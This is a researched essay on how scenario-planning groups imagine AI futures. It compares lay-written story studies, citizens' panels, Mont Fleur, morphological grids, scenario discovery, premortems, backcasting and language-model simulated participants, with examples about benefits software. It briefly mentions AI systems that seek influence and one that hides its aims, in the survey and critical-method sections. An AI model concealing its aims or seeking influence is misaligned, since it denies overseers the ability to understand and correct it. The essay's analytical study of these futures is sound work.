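The stories describe 50 kinds of harm, grouped into ten themes. The quality of journalism declines in nearly every story. Writers in all three groups also described lost jobs, false information and a more divided public. In one story, a content creator called Marcos keeps working as usual until "nobody called him anymore".

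In a workshop, a rare idea can be dropped when the group sorts and ranks its ideas. Here the writers never meet, so an idea stays in the collection even if the others would find it odd, although the researchers can still obscure it by grouping it under a broad label. Having more writers also makes rare ideas more likely to appear. If one person in 100 would think of a particular harm, a group of ten will probably miss it, but the chance that at least one person thinks of it is 66% with 106 people and 95% with 295.

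In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) used almost the same procedure in the United States. They recruited 135 people and kept 106 stories about personal chatbots. This time the writers could describe good effects, bad effects or both.

| | Effects on individuals | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 47 stories (44%) | 5 stories (5%) |
| Bad | 40 stories (38%) | 26 stories (25%) |

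Many writers expected a chatbot to be useful to its owner, for example as a diet adviser or as company for a lonely person, but hardly any expected society as a whole to benefit. Some harms came up only once, such as people abandoning religion, or a falling birth rate as people spend their time with chatbots instead of one another. A workshop would probably have dropped both at the ranking stage, perhaps rightly, but a church or a pensions ministry might want to consider them further.

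### What lay writers add and what they miss

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, asked for lists and short answers instead of stories. They recruited equal numbers of Americans from five ethnic categories and two age bands, and 295 people responded. Participants listed uses for a system like today's generative AI and for a much stronger one five to ten years away. Each then picked the use that AI would change most and described what would happen if it worked, if someone misused it, if it worked badly, and if nobody built it. Three researchers labelled about a quarter of the answers by hand, and the language model GPT-4 labelled the rest. When the researchers checked GPT-4's labels, they found moderate to substantial agreement.

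All three teams compared their results with lists of AI harms that experts had already published.

| Study | What lay people added | What they missed or rarely mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| News (119 stories) | Money worries of people in the trade, and the moral choices these force on them | Environmental costs |
| Chatbots (106 stories) | Loss of human skills, and doubts about which tasks should stay human | Technical safety, which worried few of them |
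| *Particip-AI* (295 people) | Distrust of AI and of institutions; stalled progress | Environmental costs; the workers who prepare AI's training data |

The environmental gap is the clearest. None of the 119 news stories mentioned the energy or materials that AI uses. If 2.5% of such people would have mentioned them, the chance of getting no mentions would have been only 5%. The instructions steered writers towards the news, which explains part of the gap. But in *Particip-AI*, where people could write about anything, fewer than 2% mentioned environmental harm from misuse or from poor performance. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw environmental harm as one of the likelier causes of catastrophe. A government that replaced its specialists with members of the public would therefore fill some gaps in its scenarios but create an environmental one.

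Some lay people thought of extinction without prompting. About 17 of the 295 participants in *Particip-AI* mentioned it when describing misuse or unintended results, and about six did when describing poor performance. So an organiser who recruits lay people rather than specialists worried about takeover won't necessarily hear only about jobs.

The "added" column should be read with some caution, because nobody gave experts the same task. The published lists cover AI in general or one kind of system, and a list of categories will always seem less detailed than a hundred stories about particular people. If Kieslich and colleagues had asked an expert for a story about a struggling journalist, the expert might have written about money worries too.

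*Particip-AI* also asked about the harm of doing without a technology, which scenario writers easily forget. Participants wrote that immigrants would miss out on help with translation, that homeless people needed services that were easier to reach, and that public agencies would go on wasting money. The harm that people saw in not developing a use was a stronger predictor of whether they wanted it developed (a standardised coefficient of 0.27) than the harm they saw in misuse (−0.08) or poor performance (−0.12). Overall, 83% wanted their chosen use developed, but they had picked it from their own ideas, so many of them probably liked it already.

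In some of the chatbot stories, characters get stuck with customer service bots that can't help them. These stories come close to a future missing from the British government's five scenarios, in which everyone depends on AI that isn't very good. But the impacts that the researchers report from the two sets of stories don't include wrongly refused benefit claims. The first study was about news, and the second took whoever signed up. Recruiting "other people" is too vague a plan for finding a particular kind of failure, so an organiser who wants to hear about benefits offices has to find people who have dealt with one.

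### Do different people write different futures?

The three groups in the news study emphasised different harms. Consumers wrote most about wellbeing, including addiction and mental illness, and about no longer knowing what to trust. Content creators described the decline of journalism in the most detail and cared more about copyright. Developers brought up hacking and proposed far more technical fixes. These differences are consistent with people drawing on what they know from work and home. They are also better evidence than the impressions of the Intelligence Rising facilitators, because the participants all answered the same question within about a month.

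However, the groups' instructions differed only in who the main character had to be. The researchers told each group to write about one of its own, because people in a trial had struggled to imagine characters unlike themselves. A consumer who has to write about a consumer will describe how the news affects someone at home. A developer told to write about a consumer might have done the same. Giving half of each group a main character from another group would show how much of the difference came from the writers and how much from the assigned character.

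Some writers in Poland, where 26 of the 119 lived, connected AI with Russia's war against Ukraine and the false information around it. Kieslich and colleagues call this difference between countries anecdotal because they had too few people per country for a proper comparison.

The chatbot study tested statistically for differences between writers. Bad effects appeared in 59% of the stories by White participants and 44% of those by other participants. This surprised the researchers, because AI systems have often discriminated against people of colour. Of the participants who had experienced discrimination at least sometimes, 39% described good effects, compared with 51% of the rest, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The study found no detectable link between what people wrote and their gender, age, education, income, interest in AI or use of chatbots.

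The one significant result may also be due to chance. The researchers ran 18 tests, covering nine characteristics and two outcomes, and at the usual 5% level about one test in 20 comes out significant when there is no real effect. They describe the results as exploratory. A government shouldn't use them to decide how many people of each race to invite.

What people read beforehand also affects what they write. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026), 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries worked in 11 teams. Each team used a Futures Wheel, writing an event in the middle of a page, its consequences around it, and then the consequences of those. Some teams started from risks listed by 45 AI practitioners, and the others started from risks listed by language models playing the parts of many affected people. The teams that started from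 the language models' list came up with more risks, especially ones that affect society as a whole or arise from how people interact with chatbots.

The study had only eleven teams, and the researchers were testing their own tool, but similar people still produced different futures after reading different lists. Whoever writes the background text for a citizens' workshop therefore has some of the influence the workshop was meant to share among citizens. If an AI company supplies the description of what AI can do, participants may never hear about systems the company would rather not discuss.

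### Asking the public who should act

Lay people can also propose what to do about a scenario. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues showed 40 Americans short scenarios about AI and the news. Each person read three scenarios and, for each one, named four people or organisations that could prevent the harm and said what each should do. The researchers merged the 480 or so proposals into 228, covering 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action. Another 86 people then rated how much they agreed with a sample of these proposals and how high a priority each should be.

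| Actor | Share of the 228 proposals | Share of the top-priority proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

People in the first survey thought of the government first, but raters in the second preferred to leave the work to publishers, companies and schools. Raters liked fact-checking, labels on AI-generated content and lessons about AI, and they gave bans and strict limits low scores. How often people suggested an idea was a poor guide to how highly raters scored it. Only one proposal said that technology companies should get users' consent before training personalisation software on them, yet raters gave it 6.24 out of 7 for agreement. The researchers would have dropped this proposal if they had kept only ideas that several people suggested.

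Respondents also named actors that rules on AI tend to overlook. To address unemployment, they wanted unions to make employers handle layoffs fairly when AI replaces workers. None of the outside experts named for the British government's scenarios worked for a union, so this is a small example of non-experts noticing a missing group.

Other proposals were weak. Barnett and colleagues considered automated fact-checking implausible and thought it potentially dangerous to let governments punish people for sharing false information. A specialist would have spotted both problems quickly. This suggests a division of labour in which the public proposes ideas and specialists check them. The specialists should have to explain each rejection, because otherwise they can drop whatever seems unfamiliar to them.

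### Writers outside the United States and Europe

The largest efforts elsewhere are discussions and surveys, which seldom produce full scenarios. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 30 people in Nigeria and 23 each in Japan and Germany, chosen to vary in gender, age and knowledge of AI. In sessions of three and a half or six hours, organised with local partners, participants tried out generative AI, discussed its consequences and who would be affected, and developed a shared picture of a desirable future in education, public services or the arts. The series later reached India, Mexico and Bolivia. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) reports a total of 284 participants in six countries, including those in sessions on software that analyses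 faces.

Public services were one of the topics, so a Nigerian or Bolivian participant had an obvious chance to talk about an office that uses a computer to refuse people. But the organisers asked for desirable futures, and people describing the service they would like may mention its failures only in passing. Organisers who want to find omissions should also ask how things could go wrong.

The *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), covers far more people. Over seven rounds, CIP asked more than 6,000 people in 70 countries how they use AI, whether they trust it and why. The United Nations development agency has also collected views through its local innovation teams, and Boy (2025), in *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority*, draws on participatory work in 16 countries. A scenario team can learn from such projects what matters to people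 in places where it knows nobody, but not which futures those people would have written, because CIP picks the topics.

Even a survey can reveal subjects that scenario writers neglect, if people can answer in their own words. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) surveyed people in countries including Nigeria, Cameroon, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, and many respondents wanted AI kept away from art and sacred rituals. The best-known AI scenarios concentrate on power, war and work, so someone who read only those would be unlikely to guess that using AI to create a ritual could offend people more than using it for office work.

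### Whom to invite, and when to let them meet

An organiser can identify the people an AI system affects before inviting anyone. Zhou and colleagues start with a few roles, such as developers, managers, users and regulators, and ask for each role who else the system affects or who else influences it. They repeat the question for each new role until no more appear. A language model answers the question in their tool, but an organiser could ask real people instead.

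For benefits software, the first list might contain the minister, the supplier and the caseworker. The caseworker would add claimants and the staff who hear appeals. An advice charity might add landlords who don't get their rent, relatives who fill in the forms, and food banks that get busier when payments stop. A few rounds would take an afternoon and could identify people no engineer in the original group would have named.

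The map can also leave people out. The tool merges roles with similar descriptions, so it could combine "claimant" and "claimant who can't read" into one entry, although the second person is much more likely to lose an appeal. And if each real person suggests people they know, the organiser may end up with another circle of friends, like Global Business Network's advisers.

Organisers of citizens' panels typically pick residents partly by lot instead of relying only on people they know, give them time to question experts, and ask them for recommendations. Hohendanner and colleagues list earlier panels, juries and councils on high-risk AI, AI in healthcare, explanations of AI decisions, and biometrics (recognising people by features such as their faces). A lottery is fair, but it can easily miss small groups. If 2% of adults have had a benefit claim wrongly refused, a random panel of 25 has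 only a 40% chance of including one of them. It would need 149 members for a 95% chance. Deliberately inviting two such people costs less than enlarging the panel, and organisers can still fill most of the seats by lottery and reserve a few.

Separate groups could also write in parallel and meet afterwards. If the chances of knowing about wrongly refused claims and mentioning them are the same as in the earlier example, a mixed group of five engineers and five welfare workers raises the problem about 39% of the time. Five welfare workers on their own raise it about 38% of the time, so separating the groups doesn't make the problem more likely to come up.

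The advantage comes later, when the group decides what to keep. If the mixed group keeps half of such points, the problem appears in its finished scenarios 19% of the time. If the welfare workers keep 80%, because more of them can see why the problem matters, it appears in theirs 30% of the time. The 80% is a guess, but the reasoning fits the hidden-profile experiments, in which a lone member seldom persuaded the rest. The welfare workers would also bring a finished story to the joint meeting, which is harder to dismiss than a word on a sticky note.

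Parallel writing costs more because it needs two facilitators and an extra meeting. It may also deepen the divisions that Hodgkinson and Healey wanted to avoid, as each group defends its own scenarios. And participants in the joint meeting can still discard everything the groups wrote. One safeguard would be to require at least one scenario from each group in the final set.

### Mont Fleur: opponents in one room

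South Africa's Mont Fleur project did the opposite, bringing rivals together from the start. In 1991 and 1992, while political parties were negotiating an end to white minority rule, 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people from the left to the right met at a conference centre near Stellenbosch. Adam Kahane, then a scenario planner at Shell, led the meetings and asked participants to discuss what could happen rather than what they wanted to happen.

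They settled on four stories. In *Ostrich*, the white government avoids a real settlement. In *Lame Duck*, a weak transitional government drags on and nobody invests. In *Icarus*, a popular new government spends far beyond its means and the economy crashes. In *Flight of the Flamingos*, the economy grows slowly and most people benefit. The team then presented the stories to political parties, companies and the public.

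*Icarus* was the scenario that warned against the left's own likely programme, and people from the left had helped to write it. Two team members came from the African National Congress: Trevor Manuel, who later became finance minister, and Tito Mboweni, who became governor of the central bank. The new government kept tight control of its spending, but it is hard to say how much the scenarios contributed, because foreign investors, lenders and the state of the public finances also pushed it towards restraint.

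Mont Fleur is good evidence that opponents can agree on a set of possible futures while still disagreeing about which one they want. It is weaker evidence that a mixed group imagines a wider range of futures, because nobody had a second group write scenarios for comparison. The team's members differed much more in politics than in status. Critics on the left, such as the political economist Patrick Bond, have seen such exercises as deals in which leaders settled economic policy among themselves before poor South Africans could vote on it. In a similar exercise on AI, company executives, union leaders, safety researchers and civil rights campaigners could probably also agree on four futures, but all four might still leave out people who claim benefits.

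### Second-hand ideas and missing people

Some of what lay people write comes from the news or from films. Kieslich and colleagues think that lost jobs and false information appeared in all three groups partly because the public debate was full of them. A story about killer robots may reflect films more than it reflects AI. But specialists also repeat what they have read, and most of them have read the same things. An organiser could measure the problem by counting the harms in the stories that had not appeared in the previous year's news coverage. The two birth-rate and religion stories would probably score well on this test, whatever their other merits.

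In both story studies, the researchers removed roughly one in eight on-topic stories because a chatbot had probably written them. This was in the early days of ChatGPT, and today's chatbots write much better stories. An organiser who wants accounts of human experience may therefore have to collect them in person or by telephone.

That would also help with a more basic weakness, which is that people on Prolific are not the people AI scenarios leave out. In the news study, 89% of the writers described themselves as White, 71% had a degree, and all spoke fluent English. The chatbot study missed people with poor digital skills, and someone who can't manage an online benefits form is unlikely to have an account on a survey website. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend face-to-face workshops with the help of charities.

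Meeting in person doesn't guarantee a broad mix of participants either. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes two workshops for the general public, with eight and six people, including legal experts, students, priests, journalists and retirees. Workshops that rely on volunteers tend to get people with free time and an interest in the subject. Paying wages and covering travel, childcare and interpreters would bring in others.

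One participant can't speak for a continent, and even the 30 people in the Nigerian workshops can't represent a country of more than 200 million. How much this matters depends on what the organiser wants to know. A researcher estimating how many Nigerians fear losing their jobs to AI needs a large, representative sample, but one person is enough to identify a future that everyone else has missed, if she has seen the beginnings of it. For example, a nurse in Lagos whose clinic lost its records when a foreign supplier withdrew can describe what happened, and other people can then judge whether it could happen elsewhere. It becomes a problem when an organiser treats her as a representative of all 54 African countries and asks her to approve the whole set of scenarios.

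### Taking part without any power

Participants rarely control what happens to their ideas. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of 59 works that used scenarios about the future of computing, found only five in which participants owned the process. The study of remedies shows how much researchers can decide even in a project with democratic aims. They ranked the harms that lay people had written about in earlier work, and an expert on the team then replaced three of the top ten with harms that policy could more easily address. One of the harms removed was changing job roles, so someone who had written a story about a journalist's changing job would not have found the subject in the next round. A language model wrote the scenarios that participants read and the summaries intended for policymakers. Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to inform policymakers, not replace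 them, which is reasonable given that their 126 American participants were not a representative sample.

Larger consultations can have the same limit. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a "Citizens' Track" for the United Nations' talks on AI. Among other things, it would make the findings of public dialogues visible at the venue and in the sessions. Delegates would find it harder to say they hadn't heard the public's views, but they could still ignore them. This problem hardly arose at Mont Fleur, because several of the writers would soon help govern the country.

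Participation can even do harm when participants have no influence. A ministry that has held a citizens' workshop can say that it consulted the public, which may make it harder for critics to object to a plan even if the workshop didn't change it. People who gave their time and saw no effect are also unlikely to come again.

The expense of involving the public doesn't justify leaving them out altogether. At the advertised rates, the people who wrote the 156 news stories were paid about £1,700 in total, and the 126 people in the study of remedies about $460. These figures exclude the website's fees and the researchers' salaries. The larger burden is the time it takes to read everything, check what is plausible and turn a 300-word story into a scenario that a ministry can test a plan against. In-person groups with interpreters and paid leave would cost many times more, but still little compared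 with a national computing centre.

In return, organisers could give participants a small but definite power, such as the right to add one scenario of their choice to the final set. Specialists could correct its technical mistakes but not remove it. If the set has room for only four scenarios, one of the specialists' would have to be dropped, and in some years that would be the one about the danger that actually arrives. But the ministry would have to test its plans against a future it had not picked, and the set might finally include a scenario in which people need the appeals office.

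## Which procedures make any group search more widely?

Avin (2024) points out in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that a group that is too narrow gives a partial view, but one that is too broad can become unmanageable. An organiser can also use procedures that change how a group searches for futures, whatever its makeup. Psychologists have tested a few of these procedures, though on decisions and plans rather than on scenarios.

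### Combining every driver

In morphological analysis, a group keeps all its drivers instead of choosing two as axes. It gives each driver a few possible values, considers every combination, discards the contradictory ones, and writes scenarios from a few of the rest.

| Driver | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress | Slow; steady; fast |
| Suppliers of leading systems | One company; a few; many |
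| Powerful open-weight models | Available; not available |
| Role of software in benefit decisions | None; advises staff; decides, with appeals; decides, with no real chance to appeal |
| Relations between the US and China | Rivalry; cooperation |

These give 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 144 combinations. Most contradictions involve only two values, so the planners can check the 77 pairs of values from different drivers instead of examining every combination. Striking out a pair removes every combination that contains it. They might decide that one company can't be the only supplier if anybody can download a powerful model, which removes 24 combinations. If they also think that a US–China rivalry would produce at least two suppliers, that removes another 12, leaving 108.

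The planners then look for a few combinations that differ as much as possible. In the set below, any two scenarios differ on four of the five drivers. Four scenarios can't all differ from one another on all five, because two of the drivers have only two values.

| | Progress | Suppliers | Open models | Benefit decisions | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slow | Many | Available | Software decides, no real appeal | Rivalry |
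| B | Slow | One | Not available | Software advises staff | Cooperation |
| C | Fast | A few | Not available | Software decides, with appeals | Rivalry |
| D | Steady | A few | Available | No software | Cooperation |

Every value appears at least once. The appeals office would be busy in scenario C and badly needed in scenario A, though it looked like a waste of money on the two-axis grid.

However, the grid can produce unfamiliar combinations only from drivers that the group thought of. If nobody had listed the role of software in benefit decisions, the grid would have 36 combinations, none of them involving refused claims. The group can also lose futures when it strikes out pairs. Planners who assume that nobody would let mediocre software decide claims alone would remove nine more combinations, including A, although Australia's Robodebt scheme came close to doing this with simple arithmetic.

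Some planners score the pairs instead of just keeping or striking them. In cross-impact balance analysis, which Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, apply to Germany's energy transition, each value of one driver gets a score from −3 to +3 for how strongly it promotes each value of another. In a scenario z, the total score for value l of driver j is:

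θⱼ,ₗ(z) = Σ C(zᵢ → l), summed over every other driver i

zᵢ is the value that driver i has in the scenario. The scenario counts as consistent if every driver has its highest-scoring value, with ties allowed. Suppose slow progress contributes −2 to the score of software that decides without appeals, many suppliers contribute +1, and the other drivers contribute 0. The total is −1, so scenario A fails the test if any other role for the software scores 0 or more. The scoring makes the group's reasoning easier to check, but it favours futures in which everything fits together, and governments sometimes do things that don't fit. Because of this, Ross and Ross add random shocks to the scores, though they acknowledge the method still doesn't model sudden breaks with the existing system.

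### What happened when AI researchers used such grids

For its first set of AI scenarios, the Government Office for Science defined two extremes for each of five drivers, which gave 32 combinations. Consistency checks left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Voting is quick, but a scenario that only two people consider important will usually be left out.

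The Centre for Future Generations published its reasons for cutting 25 drivers to nine. It wanted drivers that didn't depend on one another, so it dropped job loss as "downstream" of how autonomous AI systems become. It dropped public backlash as "upstream" because a backlash would mainly affect things like the chance of a treaty. These reasons are technically sensible, but nearly everything that happens to ordinary people is downstream of the technology, so a group that strictly requires independent drivers will tend to leave the affected population off its list.

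With nine yes-or-no drivers, ruling out a single pair of driver values removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The Centre ruled out an AI arms race in which AI can't yet greatly speed up its own development, although governments might start one out of fear alone. It also left out powerful open-weight models that nobody misuses on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Publishing such decisions lets outsiders argue with them and catch mistakes. For example, the Centre defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but describes it as at least a year when explaining why it ruled out a combination containing this driver.

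The grid of 15 million combinations mentioned earlier comes from *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022). *AI Alternative Futures*, a call for survey participants on an online forum, sets out the planned steps. Respondents ranked the three or four values of each driver by plausibility and by impact. The plan was then to average the rankings, check pairs of values for consistency, and have an algorithm group similar results into clusters. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and the published study has four scenarios: "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". Respondents were less sure about a single powerful AI agent than about a world of many interacting systems, and they were concerned about AI that seeks influence.

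When people rank single values instead of whole stories, they can't reject a future just because its story is unfamiliar. But averaging the ranks hides minority views. If 45 of 50 respondents rank a value last out of four and five rank it first, its average rank is 3.7, which doesn't show that five people thought it the most likely. Also, none of the 14 drivers covers jobs, wages or public services such as the benefits office, so even 15 million combinations can leave these out.

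According to Convergence Analysis, people can reason directly about only four to six drivers at once. Hua and Belfield reached that limit when they studied whether the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. Their five drivers gave 486 combinations, so they considered each driver separately. Convergence Analysis objects that this misses interactions between drivers. For example, if very capable AI arrives early, that could be good if such systems are easy to control but terrible if they aren't.

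Nobody appears to have tested whether groups that use morphological analysis leave out less than groups that use two axes. Both kinds of group would need to start from the same list of drivers, since otherwise a better list might explain the result.

### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

Scenario discovery starts with a plan, which analysts model on a computer. They run the model thousands of times under different assumptions and mark the runs in which the plan fails. An algorithm then searches for a simple description that fits most of the failures, and this description becomes the scenario. Researchers at RAND developed the method and used it with a water agency in southern California. The agency's plan became very expensive in runs that combined a drier climate, less imported water, and less rain soaking through to the groundwater.

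Suppose the benefits software makes a million decisions a year and the appeals office can hear 30,000 cases. Analysts don't know what share of decisions will be wrongful refusals (0% to 10%) or what share of the people wrongly refused will appeal (0% to 100%). If they treat every value in these ranges as equally likely, the office is overwhelmed in about 34% of the simulated futures. In 82% of those failures, at least 5% of decisions are wrongful refusals and at least 40% of the people wrongly refused appeal. The office is overwhelmed in 93% of the futures that meet both conditions.

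Nobody in the group had to imagine this scenario or defend it as plausible, so the method helps when a group would otherwise drop a combination because it seems too strange. But the model can't produce a cause that its builders left out, and many political effects of AI are hard to quantify.

How analysts define failure matters as much as the model they use. If 10% of decisions are wrongful refusals but only a fifth of those people appeal, the office receives 20,000 cases and copes easily. The analysts would count this as a success, although 80,000 people have lost their benefits without a hearing. In this model, the easiest way to protect the plan is to make appealing harder. A group can avoid this problem by asking people who claim benefits what they would count as failure before the analysts run the model.

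### Assuming that the plan has already failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a much cheaper method, the premortem. It takes under an hour:

1. The organiser tells the group to imagine that it is 2035 and the plan has failed badly.
2. Everyone spends a few minutes alone, writing down why it failed.
3. Each person reads out one reason in turn until nobody has any left.
4. The group decides what to change in the plan.

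Criticising a colleague's plan usually feels disloyal, but in a premortem the organiser asks for it. The method is therefore most likely to help when somebody knows about a problem but would otherwise keep quiet. In the earlier example, a group of nine engineers and one welfare worker heard about wrongly refused claims 11% of the time. If a premortem raised each person's chance of mentioning what they know from 30% to 90%, the group would hear about the problem 33% of the time. Even if everyone mentioned what they knew, the figure would only reach 36%, the chance that anyone in the group knows about the problem.

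A premortem can also miss harms that don't count as failures of the plan. If the ministry introduced the software to save money and it does, the group may not think to ask who stopped receiving payments.

The evidence for premortems is encouraging but limited. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 people assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. That is useful if people were overconfident, but it doesn't show that they found more of the dangers. In 1989, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it was certain. This study is the source of advocates' frequent claim that imagining a failure has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. But whether people pictured the event in the past or the future made little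 difference, and a longer list of reasons need not be more accurate.

### Working backwards from an extreme outcome

Planners can also begin with an outcome and ask what would have to happen first. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) calls this backcasting. Planners mostly use it to reach a goal, such as an economy without carbon emissions, but it also works for outcomes they want to avoid, such as a pandemic that spreads unchecked.

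A group might start by imagining that in 2035, nobody who is wrongly refused a benefit can get the decision reversed. For that to happen, the ministry must have closed its appeals office. It might have done so because few people were appealing, perhaps because a new online form was too difficult. The group has now worked back to something that could happen next year, and it has found a warning sign, a fall in appeals while the number of refusals stays the same.

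Working backwards from an outcome helps most with futures that a group would otherwise dismiss. Members can explain how the outcome could come about without agreeing that it is likely. A story with a clear chain of causes tends to seem more plausible, but this can also make people take an improbable disaster too seriously. The group must still choose the outcome, and most people who think about AI have the same few extremes in mind. Avin borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for debates that swing between utopia and catastrophe and neglect everything in between. An organiser could therefore require at least one starting outcome that is bad but not catastrophic.

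Townend and colleagues add that working out what needs to be done is different from being able to do it. A group may identify the year in which a law on appeals would have prevented the disaster and still not know how to get parliament to pass it.

### Asking who gains, who loses and who decides

Unlike these methods, the critical scenario method, developed by George Cairns, Martyna Śliwa and George Wright, specifically prompts a group to think about affected people. It adds questions from the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg to the standard workshop. For each scenario, the group asks where events are heading, whether that is desirable, who gains and who loses through which mechanisms of power, and what anyone should do about it.

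In the British government's *Augmented Growth* scenario, AI improves public services and the economy booms. The questions could go as follows:

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Who gains? | Patients who get treatment sooner; the companies that supply the software; a treasury with lower costs |
| Who loses? | People whose cases are too unusual for the software; staff who used to sort out such cases |
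| Who decides? | Ministers and suppliers, mostly through contracts that the public never reads |
| Who has no say? | Claimants who can't use an online service |

Asking who loses lets a group notice a gap without already knowing what belongs there. Ten engineers may know nothing about appeals, but they can probably work out that somebody gets refused and that none of them has met such a person. They could then go and find one. The method helps much less with technical failures. A group could answer all the questions carefully and still not realise that an AI system was hiding its aims.

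Engineers who guess at a claimant's troubles may also guess wrong, and an organiser might rely on their guesses instead of asking claimants. Researchers don't seem to have run a controlled test of whether the questions lead groups to include more affected people, though they could easily do so by giving the questions to only half of a set of similar groups.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

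A group may hear about a problem and drop it because nobody argues for keeping it. One traditional remedy is for the organiser to appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against whatever the others favour. Charles Schwenk reviewed the experiments in 1990 and found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on unchallenged expert advice.

Sincere dissenters seem to work better than appointed ones. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing each kind and found that sincere dissenters prompted the others to come up with more and better ideas, even when the group knew that the appointed dissenter agreed with the view they had been told to argue. One explanation is that listeners don't have to take an assigned argument seriously, because the speaker was told to make it.

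In a study of 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. The study is more relevant here than most experiments on students because its participants had jobs like those of people who attend scenario workshops.

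In Stasser and Titus's student elections, groups that started out divided did no better than groups that agreed. In 2006, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a similar problem about hiring someone, and there the divided groups found the best candidate more often than groups that agreed, even when none of their members had preferred that candidate at first. So disagreement can lead people to share more of what they know, though apparently not in every setting.

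In a scenario group, appointed critics and sincere dissenters also differ in what they know. An engineer appointed to speak for benefit claimants can only say what an engineer imagines they would say. An appointed critic can still usefully attack the group's reasoning, such as a decision to strike out a pair of values. The drawback of sincere dissenters is that the organiser has to find them and the group has to put up with them, including when they are wrong.

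### Can language models stand in for missing people?

Language models are trained on text about welfare offices, hospitals and courts, and querying one costs very little. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could list the risks of four products: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that would match people who want assisted dying with providers.

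The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini play six participants, each with an attitude to AI described in a word or so, from "alarmed" through "curious" to "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the consequences the model predicted were negative. The six worked separately through a Futures Wheel for each product, ending with effects on society. Models then sorted risks from benefits and removed duplicates. The researchers ran this process 30 times per product. Depending on the product, an average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, which sorting and removing duplicates reduced to 27 to 47 distinct risks.

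For comparison, 42 experts and 42 lay people did the same exercise alone, and 36 of these 84 could ask an AI for suggestions. Another 170 experts then rated 110 of the model's risks, and a further 120 rated 89 risks from the human participants. Neither group of raters knew where the risks came from.

| Who listed the risks | Number of risks per product | Share that experts rated as systemic |
|---|---|---|
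| Simulated participants | 25–32 | 84–100% |
| People without AI help | 7–20 | 12–50%, and 100% in one case |
| People with AI help | 13–32 | 24–63% |

"Systemic" meant that a risk could affect society or markets on a large scale. Raters found the risks people came up with less original than the model's, but more likely and more severe. The model's risks were not very original either. Their highest average novelty score, for the griefbot, was 2.99 out of 5.

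Part of the model's lead probably comes from the instructions. The simulated participants worked from a definition of "systemic" based on the European Union's rules for AI, and the raters used the definition in those rules, so a model that follows instructions well will score well. The model often described risks in the language of a consultant's report, with phrases such as "regulatory fragmentation", while lay people wrote things like "People could lose their jobs". A ministry needs to hear about both kinds of risk, but the scoring favours the kind the model wrote.

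The most useful evidence of what the model omitted comes from seven specialists in fields related to the products, who reviewed 85 of its risks for the toy, the griefbot and the assisted-dying app. They found the lists broad, and one said that "there were a few risks that I never thought about in this way". But they also added 19 missing risks. For example, a child might tell the toy about being abused, and no teacher or police officer would find out. The app might create a grey market in drugs, and discarded toys would add to electronic waste.

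That last addition filled a consistent gap, because the simulated participants named almost no environmental risks. A larger model, GPT-5, produced about 122 consequences per run instead of 81, but still almost no environmental harms. Lay writers also rarely named them in the studies described earlier, so adding a language model to a citizens' workshop might not fill the gap. Running the model more often wouldn't help much either, because the number of new risks levelled off after about 20 runs and the mix of topics was more than 95% similar from one run to the next. Fröhling and colleagues suggest asking explicitly for different kinds of risk, which seems a better use of the time.

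They also caution that models recombine what people have already anticipated and don't find "unknown unknowns". This matters less for a scenario group than it may seem, because what a group leaves out is usually new only to its members. Journalists, judges and researchers have written a great deal about wrongly refused benefits, so a model asked about software in public services could easily list such cases for a group of ten engineers. It is much less likely to find a harm that has happened only in one clinic in Lagos and that nobody has written about.

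#### Similar ideas and flattened people

If every group consults the same few language models, their scenarios may become more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had nearly 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. If a government asked ten ministries to write scenarios with the same chatbot, each set might likewise improve while the ten together covered fewer possibilities. Members can reduce this danger by writing their own lists before they see the model's, since the experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggested that people's ideas depend on the list they start from.

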